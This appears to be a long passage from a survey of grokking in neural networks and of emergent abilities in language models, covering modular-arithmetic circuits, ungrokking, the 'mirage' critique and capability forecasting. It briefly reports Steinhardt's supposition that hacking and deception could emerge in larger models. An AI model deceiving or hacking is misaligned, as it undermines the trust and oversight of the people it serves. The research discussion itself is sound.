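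The method is easier to follow modulo 7. Suppose the problem is 5 + 4, so the answer is 2. Space the seven numbers evenly around a circle, 51.4° apart. Then 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. The network represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. It combines them using two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y

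sin(x + y) = sin x · cos y + cos x · sin y

The results are −0.22 and 0.97, the cosine and sine of 102.9°, which is the position of 2. The sum wraps around automatically because going once around a circle leads back to the start.

The network then gives each candidate answer a score equal to the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the position it has calculated. The score is 1 for the right answer and less for all the others. The network repeats the calculation on other circles, where consecutive numbers are further apart, and adds up the scores.

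| Candidate answer | Numbers 51.4° apart | Numbers 102.9° apart | Numbers 154.3° apart | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.50 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.50 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.50 |

The extra circles matter more when there are more numbers. With 113 numbers on a single circle, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, almost as high as the right one. Nanda's network used five circles, each with its own spacing, or frequency. When the group removed those five frequencies from the network's output, its performance fell to chance. When they removed everything else, its loss fell by 70%. These results are strong evidence that the network actually used this method.

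Not every network learns addition this way. According to Quanta Magazine, a team at MIT found a second method, which they called the "pizza" algorithm. Varieties of the two methods accounted for only about 40% of the algorithms their networks learned, and the team couldn't decipher the rest.

Multiplication looked different from addition until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that a network can turn one into the other. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, so multiplying two of them amounts to adding their exponents. For example, 6 is 3³ and 4 is 3⁴, so their product is 3⁷, which equals 3 because the powers repeat every six steps. Power's group had pointed out that multiplication and addition of this kind are the same problem for a network given only arbitrary symbols.

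### Gradual change before the jump

Once Nanda's group knew the five frequencies, they could look for them at earlier stages of training. They measured how well the network would do using only the circle method, which they called the restricted loss, and how well it would do on its training sums without that method, which they called the excluded loss. The excluded loss shows how much the network still relied on memorization.

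| Epochs | Ordinary training and test loss | Circle method alone | Training sums without the circle method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Training loss falls, test loss stays high | Poor | Improving |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Both flat | Starts to improve | Getting worse |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Test loss drops suddenly | Still improving | Levels off |

For 8,000 epochs, the network was replacing memorization with the circle method, but the usual curves did not show the change. Nanda and colleagues explain the sequence through weight decay. The network memorizes first because it can learn to do so quickly. Once its training answers are right, becoming more confident lowers the loss only a little, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. The circle method gives the same answers with smaller weights, so it gradually grows stronger.

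Test accuracy stays low during this time because the memorized part still adds large, wrong scores on sums the network has never seen. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other operations, describes this as noise that obscures the general method. When the circle method is strong enough, weight decay removes the remaining memorization, and test accuracy jumps.

The measures are limited because the group could identify which frequencies to look for only from the finished network. They acknowledged that they could not predict when the jump would come. According to Communications of the ACM, Irina Rish's team at the Université de Montréal found a possible warning sign. In their experiments, the training loss of networks that later grokked oscillated early on.

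### A theory that predicted new effects

In *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), Varma, Shah and colleagues explained the familiar grokking curve and predicted a new one. They called a method efficient if it produces confident answers with small weights, and argued that memorizing becomes less efficient as the training set grows, while applying a general rule does not.

Suppose the circle method needs weights whose squares total 1,000, however many training sums there are, and memorizing needs a total of 1 per training sum. With 3,800 training sums, the circle method's total is about a quarter of the total for memorizing, so weight decay favors the circle method. With 500, the total for memorizing is half that of the circle method, so weight decay favors memorizing. The totals are equal at 1,000 training sums, which Varma's group would call the critical dataset size.

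The theory implies that grokking should be reversible. A network that has learned the general rule should go back to memorizing if it is trained further on fewer examples than the critical number. The group trained networks on every sum modulo 113 until the networks got them all right, then continued training on only a subset of them. Below a certain subset size, test accuracy fell almost to zero, which the group called "ungrokking". As they had also predicted, this threshold did not depend on the strength of weight decay.

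Near the critical size, neither method has much of an advantage, so a network could end up with a mixture of both, though the theory didn't require this. In 200 runs with 1,500 to 2,050 training sums, at least six ended with clearly partial generalization, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before they got everything right.

Varma and colleagues published their predictions together with the results, so no dated record shows that the predictions came first. But as far as they knew, nobody had reported either effect before, so the results are much stronger evidence for their account than explaining the original curve again would be. Quanta Magazine reports a separate experiment in which a team at the University of Maryland included wrong answers in the training data. After grokking, the network gave the correct answers even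 to the problems whose wrong answers it had memorized. This fits the same account, because if memorizing each wrong answer takes extra weight, weight decay should remove those exceptions.

The theory doesn't explain why networks learn the general method more slowly, or why the delay grows so fast as data become scarce. It also depends on weight decay, which Power's division run didn't use. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete, and suggest that gradient descent may also favor efficient methods, though less strongly than weight decay does.

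### Grokking without weight decay

Power's networks could grok without weight decay or other regularization, but Nanda's never did. Lucas Prieto and colleagues offered a reason for such failures in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). A network that has memorized its data can keep lowering its loss by scaling up its scores, which raises the probability it assigns to its answers without changing them. Eventually the probability of the right answer gets so close to 1 that the computer rounds it to exactly 1, so the loss becomes zero and learning stops. On this account, weight decay helps by keeping the scores small, and changing the calculation to avoid the rounding can let a network generalize late without weight decay.

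This explains what can prevent grokking, but not why generalization takes so long. In 2023, Tanishq Kumar and colleagues proposed an explanation that doesn't require weight decay. A network trains "lazily" if its parameters hardly move from their random starting values. It then works much like Belkin's random-feature models, whose features never change. In "rich" training, the network learns new features suited to the task. They argued that a network groks when it first fits its training data lazily and only later learns useful features. According to *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the delay can depend on the scale of the network's outputs, how well its initial features suit the task, and the amount of data.

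In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules by using unusually large starting weights, which are one way to make a network lazy. They also eliminated grokking on arithmetic tasks. Grokking therefore isn't limited to arithmetic, but researchers had to set up the network in an odd way to see it on ordinary data.

Grokking also occurs in models that aren't neural networks. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reported it in linear regression. *On the Dynamics of Delayed Generalization in Linear Models* (Vedantam, Das and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) analyzed a classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Late in training, only the examples nearest the boundary still affect it. If most of these belong to one class, the boundary can drift away from the best position and take a long time to return. Test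 accuracy then recovers late, even though training accuracy is perfect throughout.

A model with a flat boundary can't switch from memorizing to a cleverer algorithm, so the shape of the curve is not enough to identify its cause. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) makes the same point. Several mechanisms can probably delay generalization. For modular addition with weight decay, the best-supported explanation is competition between two methods, because Nanda's group observed it directly and Varma's group used it to predict new effects.

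Even in that case, people still disagree about what causes the delay. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (November 2026) calls this question open and proposes that the network is searching for the small set of directions in which the solution can be expressed. The researchers computed those directions before training. When they used them to initialize the network and changed nothing else, the median time to grok fell from 64,050 steps to 150.

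### Is grokking a form of double descent?

In Power's division run, test loss fell, rose and then fell again, which fits the definition of double descent over training time. Xander Davies, Lauro Langosco and David Krueger tried to unify grokking and double descent in 2023. According to Varma and colleagues, Davies's group proposed that grokking requires a general solution that the network learns slowly but training ultimately favors. The group also varied the size of a Transformer and found a version of grokking in which generalization appears as model size increases.

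This idea works better for training time than for model size. In the regression example with 100 data points, the best-fitting weights come from an exact formula, with no training process, so a theory about the speed of learning can't explain the peak. Nakkiran's group saw double descent over training time only when they added wrong labels, whereas Power's group saw grokking on tables that contained none.

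The interpolation threshold provides a more limited connection. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), a review, explains that training near such a threshold can produce long delays followed by sharp changes. In simple linear models, researchers can calculate the delay from the amount of data, the strength of regularization and the geometry of the problem.

### Textbooks and practice

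Researchers quickly took up grokking, partly because anyone with a single graphics processor could reproduce it. Gwern's "grokking (NN)" directory lists two reimplementations of the original experiment and dozens of papers. Belkin told Quanta Magazine that the discovery was "very exciting and thought provoking", but he also called modular arithmetic "a drop in the ocean" compared with everything networks now do.

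Some textbooks have been less cautious. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the jump to an "aha moment" and draws conclusions about how reasoning emerges. *Agentic Large Language Models* suggests that when developers run out of new text, longer training might produce "qualitative shifts from memorization to understanding". The arithmetic experiments give little support for relying on this. The delay grew steeply as the amount of data fell, and below the critical dataset size Varma's networks went back to memorizing. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) more sensibly warns readers not to call every late improvement grokking.

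Training for longer also doesn't always produce grokking. *Too Big to Think* (2025) reports a Transformer trained on arithmetic for 1.5 million iterations that got about 98% of problems like its training examples right and none of the held-out cases. This was a single run, but it shows why a developer who sees flat accuracy on held-out cases can't tell whether the network is about to grok or never will.

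### Language models that read most text once

Power trained the network on the same few thousand problems over and over, whereas a language model is trained on most of its text only once. So it isn't obvious what memorizing first and generalizing later would mean in pretraining, or how to measure it.

Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten versions of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, saved during training. They counted a training passage as memorized once its loss had become low and stable. They reported "local" grokking, in which performance on a group of test questions rose well after the loss on similar training passages had levelled off, but found no single moment when the whole model grokked.

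Their method makes such jumps easy to find. They concentrated on questions that the model eventually answered correctly and consistently, and grouped them by when it began to do so. The accuracy of a group selected this way has to rise at about that time, whatever caused the improvement. They also focused on passages that the model had memorized early, which left more time for a delay to appear. In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) also object that Li's group fine-tuned each saved model before testing it, so the results may not reflect pretraining alone. They add that Li's group defined memorization by training loss without a comparable set of unseen examples.

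Muckatira's group tried to make such a comparison. They trained small models, with 35 to 130 million parameters, on web text for 2,000 steps, then tested whether the models preferred correct sentences such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" to incorrect ones such as "Raymond is selling this sketches". They divided the sentence pairs by whether the key phrase, here "this sketch" or "this sketches", occurred word for word in the training text.

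In their main experiments, with a 60-million-parameter model, accuracy on five grammatical tests reached 80% for familiar phrases 100 to 900 steps before it did for unfamiliar ones. A sixth test showed no delay. Those six were the only suitable tests in a collection of 67. The delays did not appear when the same sentences were divided randomly into groups of the same sizes, so group size alone can't explain them.

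The result could still have a simpler explanation. Phrases that occur in a sample of web text probably contain words that are more common, and a model may learn the grammar of common words sooner without memorizing any phrase. The group also counted a phrase as familiar if it occurred anywhere in the 2,000 steps, even if the model had reached 80% before training on it.

Neither study found anything like the delay in modular division, where the network took about a thousand times as long to generalize as to memorize. There is good reason to expect a smaller effect in pretraining, because memorizing a passage lowers the loss on later text only if something similar appears again. When a model rarely sees the same passage twice, memorization, the quick solution that delays generalization in Power's experiments, reduces the loss less.

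## Emergent abilities: the jumps reported in 2022 and what had been expected

In 2022, two groups of researchers reported that on many tasks, a family of language models can do no better than guessing over a wide range of sizes, and then a larger model succeeds. This was unexpected because a language model's loss falls smoothly as the model grows, which suggests that its scores on particular tasks should rise smoothly too.

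### Expectations before 2022

The expectation that scores on individual tasks would rise steadily was mostly implied, since few people wrote it down. Radford's group had described GPT-2's scores as rising by roughly the same number of points each time the model's size grew by a given factor. The post *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* fitted S-shaped curves to project the benchmark scores of models larger than GPT-3. Google's 540-billion-parameter model PaLM provided a test in 2022. The follow-up post *PaLM in “Extrapolating GPT-N performance”* judged PaLM to be below the trend after allowing for two years of better algorithms, and conceded that the S-curves had never had much justification. The projection gave equal weight to many benchmarks, so it couldn't show whether the score on any single task had jumped.

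Other researchers expected jumps and published their reasons. In August 2021, *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report by Rishi Bommasani and colleagues, stated that the scale of foundation models "results in new emergent capabilities". The report used "emergent" for behavior that nobody had explicitly built in. Two months later Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, used the word for a qualitative change that comes from increasing a quantity. His simplest example is ice, which stays solid as it warms and then melts. He wrote that "we should expect new behaviors to emerge routinely", some of them quite suddenly, and named hacking and deception as possible cases.

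Steinhardt (2022) took the idea from "More Is Different", a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson, and developed it that January in *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*. He listed four breaks in the history of machine learning, which came from cheap storage, cheap computation, few-shot learning and grokking. The first two were about twenty years apart and the last two only one year apart, so he argued that trends would break more and more often. He admitted that the list was probably biased toward recent events, but offered to bet on further sharp changes. In a later appendix he called extrapolating from four cases "pretty sketchy" and added that emergence is common in other sciences, especially biology.

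These statements were public and dated, and they were right about the general direction. But they gave no task, model size or score that anyone could check, and Steinhardt's clearest example, GPT-3's arithmetic, was already a year old. One commenter objected that Steinhardt had shown at most that sharp changes are hard to predict. That describes his position fairly, since he expected surprises but didn't claim to know which ones.

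### Predictable loss and unpredictable abilities

In February 2022, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic argued in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that large models combine a highly predictable loss with specific abilities that nobody can predict, much as a season's average temperature is easier to forecast than the weather on one day. Five of them had been among the ten researchers who wrote OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws.

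They gave three examples of abrupt change. The first was GPT-3's three-digit addition. The second was MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, on which small versions of DeepMind's Gopher scored under 30% and the full model scored 60%. The third was Google's program-writing models, which went from solving 6% of problems to 13% when they grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters, after improving very little over the previous hundredfold increase in size. This third example is the weakest because the gain was only seven percentage points.

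Their own experiment illustrates a different kind of unpredictability. They gave Anthropic's language models descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring program. When the description included race, the model's rate of wrongly predicting reoffending was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS. The group described this as a case of abrupt emergence, although they also reported that accuracy increased with model size and that the racial disparity rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. Nobody had designed the models to make such predictions, and a developer might never think to test for them.

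Ganguli and colleagues argued that predictable loss makes a large model a safer investment, so companies will keep building them even though no one knows in advance what they will be able to do. They advised developers to pay people to attack their models before release and to publish the methods. They also asked for tests that search for unknown abilities as well as measuring known ones. They wanted governments to support independent audits and to subsidize computing for academics, noting that a model like GPT-3 cost roughly $1 million to $10 million, far less than the $5 billion Large Hadron Collider.

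They also wanted someone to count the jumps. From experience, they believed that abrupt changes occurred in "only a minority of tasks" but were not especially rare.

### Where scores left chance

In June 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues published a count of emergent abilities in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In practice, they looked for scores that stay near chance up to some scale and then rise well above chance. They ran few new experiments and mostly collected published results from GPT-3, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and Google's conversational LaMDA models.

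They measured scale mainly by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Three of their examples show what the evidence looks like.

| Task and models | Scores at or near chance | Scores above chance |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition, GPT-3 | Under 1% up to 4.8 × 10²¹ operations | 8% at 2.3 × 10²², 80% at 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, Gopher | About 25%, the same as guessing, at 1.3 × 10²² | 60% at 5.5 × 10²³ |
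| TruthfulQA, Gopher | About chance up to 1.3 × 10²² | More than 20% above chance at 5.5 × 10²³ |

TruthfulQA consists of questions that can lead a model to repeat common falsehoods. Its designers chose questions that GPT-3 got wrong, and even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance.

The two Gopher results are less sudden than they look on a graph. DeepMind's largest Gopher model used 43 times as much computation as the next largest, so a steady gain of about 20 points per tenfold increase in computation would produce the same two MMLU scores. The data show that small models were at chance and the largest was far above it, but not how quickly the change happened or at what scale it began.

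Word in Context (WiC), a test of word meanings, is a better example of a mistaken expectation. GPT-3 had failed it, and Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's left-to-right processing was the cause. They suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both directions. Chinchilla also failed, as did a 62-billion-parameter PaLM, but a larger PaLM scored above chance with 2.5 × 10²⁴ training operations, eight times GPT-3's total. PaLM also worked from left to right, so greater scale was enough without the redesign. Brown's group had offered only a tentative diagnosis, but they had published it two years before PaLM's result.

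Wei's group also counted as emergent any technique that helps only large models. The best known is chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples in the prompt show intermediate steps before the answer. It gave no advantage on math word problems until models used about 10²³ training operations. In *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*, Wei and Tay (2022) reported that their best model solved 57% of the problems in GSM8K, a math benchmark, with this technique.

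Wei and colleagues acknowledged that the scale at which an ability first appears is not a fixed property of the ability. Researchers at Google had found that fine-tuning models to follow instructions hurt those with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at 68 billion. Soon afterward, another group got similar behavior from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different design.

### BIG-bench and PaLM

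The largest source of jumps was BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. Two members of Wei's group sorted 210 of them by hand.

| Pattern as models grow | Number of tasks |
|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above it | 67 |
| Steady improvement | 58 |
| No model better than chance | 45 |
| Other, such as noisy or worsening scores | 40 |

About a third of the tasks showed a jump, which is consistent with the earlier impression at Anthropic. Sorting the tasks required judgment, because "near chance" has no exact boundary, but the group published the full list so that others could check it.

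GPT-3 or LaMDA was the first to beat chance on 25 of the 67 tasks, and PaLM was the first on the other 42. Wei reports in *137 emergent abilities of large language models* that only the largest PaLM model succeeded on 25 of those 42. These 25 include identifying logical fallacies and using a description of someone's day to work out when they could have visited a place.

Size can't be the whole reason for PaLM's success. On 14 tasks, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance while GPT-3 and the largest LaMDA did not, even though both had more than twice as many parameters and had used more computation. Wei's group suggested that the reasons were better training data and differences in design, such as the way PaLM splits numbers into digits. A graph that puts all these models on one axis can therefore make an improvement in data look like an effect of scale.

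PaLM's average score was much less surprising. Google Research's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* reported that the model's mean score on the BIG-bench tasks it shared with Gopher and Chinchilla rose in a straight line against the logarithm of scale, as earlier models' mean scores had. An average can rise steadily even when scores on individual tasks jump. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a model goes from 0% to 100% on each of them at a different size. Each jump adds 10 points to the average, so the average climbs in equal steps although no task improves gradually. People who expected smooth progress were right if they meant averages over many tasks.

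It was also hard to guess which tasks would jump. Wei and colleagues found no clear pattern, though they noted that one might expect reasoning tasks to jump more often than others. BIG-bench tasks labeled as arithmetic or mathematics jumped relatively rarely, even though the first famous example of a jump was in arithmetic.

### A definition that includes surprise

Wei's group gave a short definition and added that, as a consequence, emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the short definition mentions neither suddenness nor unpredictability, although both are important to the group's claims.

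If emergence requires unpredictability, an ability can stop being emergent without any change in any model. Suppose that in 2019 a researcher had found a way to calculate, from the loss of small models, the size at which a model would start to add three-digit numbers. GPT-3's scores would have been the same, and addition would still be emergent by the short definition, because small models can't do it and large ones can. But it wouldn't be emergent by a definition that requires unpredictability, because the researcher could have predicted it.

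This requirement makes it partly true by definition that emergent abilities were unforeseen, because an ability that could be predicted by extending a line through the scores of smaller models would not be on the list. Someone could still have expected a listed ability for another reason. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) makes the related criticism that in other sciences emergence is a property of how a system is organized, whether or not it surprises a human observer.

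Steinhardt later proposed another such method in *Emergent Deception and Emergent Optimization*. He reasoned that an ability current models lack is a good candidate to appear later if it would lower training loss. He found that this rule fits many past cases, but he already knew those cases, and the rule doesn't predict when an ability will appear or at what model size.

Wei's group chose their examples by the shape of the curve and didn't check whether anyone had recorded, before a model existed, which tasks they expected it to begin to do. Their list is therefore not evidence of what researchers had expected. Individual tasks provide better evidence. Bender and Koller had written that a pure language model couldn't do sums, and Brown's group had looked for the cause of the WiC failure in the wrong place. Probably nobody had any expectation about most of the 67 BIG-bench tasks.

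A commenter under the PaLM post wrote that the model's "capability-spikes" were no surprise to anyone paying attention, but the comment came after the results were known. Given Steinhardt's essays, the claim is believable for jumps in general, though not for jumps on any particular task.

### How the term spread

Wei's post raised the count to 137, made up of the 67 BIG-bench tasks, 51 MMLU subjects, seven tasks from other papers and 12 prompting or training techniques. The total is less impressive than it appears, because Chinchilla passed the threshold on 44 of the MMLU subjects at the same model size, 70 billion parameters, and the next smaller Chinchilla had a tenth as many. Wei's post also went further than the paper, which had said that emergence "raises the question" of whether further scaling would add abilities. The post concluded that it would and called the idea "super exciting".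 The Decoder's *Hidden abilities of large language models* brought the count to a wider audience and described such abilities as a rationale for building larger models.

Researchers adopted the term quickly. In April 2023, *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* said it was largely impossible to predict when models will gain specific skills, citing Steinhardt, Ganguli and Wei. *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences, reports more than 5,500 citations of Wei's paper after four years. It also links the paper to public astonishment at ChatGPT, which OpenAI released five months after the paper appeared. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026), by Shu, Jia and colleagues, still describes Wei's definition as the most used in the academic literature.

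People worried about AI safety had used the idea from the start, since a dangerous ability that appears without warning leaves no time to prepare. The paper also persuaded some who had doubted sudden change. One LessWrong writer had argued against the view that AI will abruptly cross a threshold of general intelligence, but in a post about the paper called its results strong evidence that language models often make surprising jumps. The paper's graphs were also used to argue for building larger models.

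Popular accounts went further than the research. CSET quotes a *60 Minutes* voiceover saying that some AI systems were "teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have", although no scientific definition of emergence involves a model teaching itself. In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the choice of scoring rule. Opinion in Washington then turned skeptical, and the House Science Committee wrote that rigorous statistical analysis had "debunked" Wei's paper.

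## Emergent abilities: whether the jumps are real and whether they can be predicted

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that a model's chance of getting each token right can rise smoothly with size while the published score jumps. This is a narrower claim than the House committee's word "debunked" suggests. In the limitations section of their paper, which won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, they wrote that they were not claiming that language models "cannot display emergent abilities", only that some of the reported ones appeared to be mirages. Schaeffer was less careful in public, telling Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

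### How steady progress can look like a jump

Suppose a developer trains five models, each ten times larger than the last, and the share of tokens they get right rises steadily from 50% to 90%. A benchmark scores them by exact match, which gives credit only if every token of an answer is right. If errors are independent, a model that gets each token right with probability p gets an answer of L tokens right with probability p^L.

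| Model | Tokens right | Five-token answers right | Ten-token answers right | Wrong tokens per ten-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 2 | 60% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 4 |
| 3 | 70% | 16.8% | 2.8% | 3 |
| 4 | 80% | 32.8% | 10.7% | 2 |
| 5 | 90% | 59.0% | 34.9% | 1 |

On ten-token answers, the first three models look hopeless and the fifth looks fairly capable, although the number of wrong tokens falls by the same amount from each model to the next.

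A short test makes the jump look sharper. With 100 questions, the first model has a 91% chance of getting every ten-token answer wrong, so the developer would probably report a score of zero. With 10,000 questions, she would expect about ten right answers and could see that the model already had some ability.

Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps in another way. A model gets full credit if it gives the right option a higher probability than any other. If the right option's probability rises from 24% to 26% while the most probable wrong option stays at 25%, the score on the question goes from 0 to 1. The Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, would hardly change.

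The formula makes GPT-3's jump in addition seem less surprising. Accuracy on three-digit sums rose from 8.4% with 13 billion parameters to 80.4% with 175 billion. If the answer has four digits, accuracy on each digit only has to rise from about 54% to 95% to produce that jump. This is still a large improvement, but the smaller model was already getting many digits right. The calculation is rough because errors are not independent, as Schaeffer's group acknowledged.

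### Three tests of the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When answers had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped as model size increased. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, which counts the token additions, deletions and replacements needed to correct an answer, and the improvement became smooth. They also generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model did better than chance. Accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts. Four sizes are few for judging whether a curve is smooth, but the results agree with the explanation in several separate ways.

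They couldn't query Gopher, Chinchilla or PaLM, so for their second test they analysed published scores from BIG-bench, the largest single source of the reported jumps. An automatic measure of sharpness found possible jumps under at most 5 of BIG-bench's 39 main metrics. In Wei's hand-compiled list, exact match and multiple-choice grading accounted for more than 92% of the jumps, though that percentage would mean less if most BIG-bench tasks use one of those two metrics as their main score. A direct comparison using Google's LaMDA models, whose outputs were public, is more convincing. The group took tasks with a jump under multiple-choice grading and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared.

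In the third test, the group created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the group instead measured the share of images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the score jumped at a certain size. They did the same with Transformers that classify handwritten characters, by giving credit only if a model got every character in a sequence right. These experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can cause a jump, but not that it caused any particular jump in a language model.

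The group also pointed out that BIG-bench creates many opportunities for false positives. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, there are roughly 88,000 combinations, and a few may look like jumps by chance.

The 2022 BIG-bench paper had already reported that accuracy on a task could jump while the loss on the same task did not, and it discussed whether the metric was partly responsible. Schaeffer's group derived predictions from this explanation and tested them.

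### Which replies hold

One reply is that users may care about exact match, since a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that the best metric may depend on human preferences. The reply is right about usefulness, and about danger too, since a harmful plan may also work only if every step is right. But it doesn't show that the jump is unpredictable. Someone who knew that per-token accuracy had gone from 50% to 60% to 70% could guess that the next two values would be 80% and 90%, and use the formula to forecast exact-match scores of about 11% and 35%.

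Another reply is that some jumps remain when the metric changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found this on MMLU and on C-Eval, a similar set of exam questions in Chinese. The probability of the correct answer also stayed at the level of guessing, then began to rise at the same point as accuracy. The reply holds for those tests, though "jump" is a strong word for curves that bend upward and then climb gradually. Later experiments with many training runs give the reply better support.

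The last reply is that a smoother metric found afterwards is not a forecast. Schaeffer's group rescored GPT-3 three years after its release. Nobody had published a prediction of its arithmetic performance based on how many digits smaller models got wrong, although in principle someone could have. The reply is correct about what researchers expected, and later analysis cannot change that. Showing that emergent abilities are predictable requires predicting them in advance. According to Quanta Magazine, other scientists also thought that the paper did not fully dispel the idea of emergence.

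### Attempts at real prediction

OpenAI did so for GPT-4's ability to write code. Before training ended, staff registered predictions of how often the model would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming exercises. According to OpenAI's technical report, they extrapolated from models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute by fitting a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. Taking logarithms undoes the sharpening caused by exact match, because log(p^L) is L · log p.

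The forecast that OpenAI plotted was very accurate, and those for most other groups of problems were nearly as good, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. OpenAI made the forecast public only after it had succeeded, as it did with the forecast of GPT-4's loss. It also left out the 15 hardest problems. Its method needs small models that solve each problem at least occasionally, so it can't predict when a model will start solving problems that smaller ones never solve.

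The same report describes a reversed trend on a task called hindsight neglect. The model reads about a bet and its result, and must judge whether taking the bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Accuracy had fallen as models grew, but GPT-4 got nearly every question right, so extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted failure.

Du's group studied when models begin to score better than chance. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens and tested saved versions on 12 benchmarks. On eight of these, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. On the other four, every model scored at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, then improved. Models of different sizes with the same loss got about the same scores, so performance depended on how well a model predicted text, regardless of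 how it reached that level.

This explains why the size at which an ability appears can change, since a small model trained on enough text can reach the same loss as a larger one trained on less. It also suggests a way to forecast abilities, because developers can predict loss well. But they must first find the threshold, which requires a model that has already passed it. Du and colleagues trained another 28 models with up to 6 billion parameters on at most 500 billion tokens, and all of them scored close to chance on the four hard benchmarks. The 2.2 threshold applies only to that training text and that way of splitting it into tokens. The agreement between the four benchmarks is also less striking than it seems, because two are sets of exam questions and the other two are the same maths problems in English and Chinese.

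Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, developed a way to estimate the threshold at which an ability emerges before any model passes it. Fine-tuning on a task makes the ability appear in weaker models. The group fine-tuned small models on different amounts of data, measured how far the threshold moved, and fitted a formula that predicts the threshold without fine-tuning. On four benchmarks, they could in some cases predict accurately whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would do better than guessing. This is useful, but the range is short, since the largest Gopher model used 43 times as much compute as the next largest. The group also tested the method on benchmarks where large models had already succeeded, so the outcomes were known in advance.

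### Why multiple-choice scores resist forecasting

In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) followed individual questions from twelve benchmarks through five families of models. They wanted to find where, between the predictable loss and the multiple-choice score, performance stops being predictable.

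Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 40%. It answers correctly if it splits the other 60% evenly among three wrong options, since each gets only 20%, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one of them. Predicting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong answers as well as the right one.

The team measured this effect on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. For about 90% of the questions, the logarithm of the right answer's probability had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When the team divided that probability by the total for all the available options, only about 40% of the questions had a correlation that strong. Converting the result to accuracy weakened the correlation further. Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem, because gains and losses in the probabilities of wrong options don't cancel out.

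The Brier score made LaMDA's jumps disappear in the 2023 paper, but it didn't restore the lost predictability, so a curve can be smooth and still be hard to forecast. The 2023 paper recommended continuous metrics as probably better for forecasting, but the 2024 results show that such metrics are not enough for multiple-choice tests. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest predicting the probability of every wrong option on every question. They found that these probabilities tend to rise with the probability of the right answer, but for a given probability of the right answer, the probabilities of the wrong options can differ by several powers of ten.

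### The same model with a different random seed

Nearly all the graphs in this debate show one training run at each model size, because large models are expensive to train. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained models that differed only in their random seed, a number that determines a run's arbitrary choices, such as the starting values of the parameters and the order of the training examples. They found that at some sizes, whether a model acquires an ability depends on the seed.

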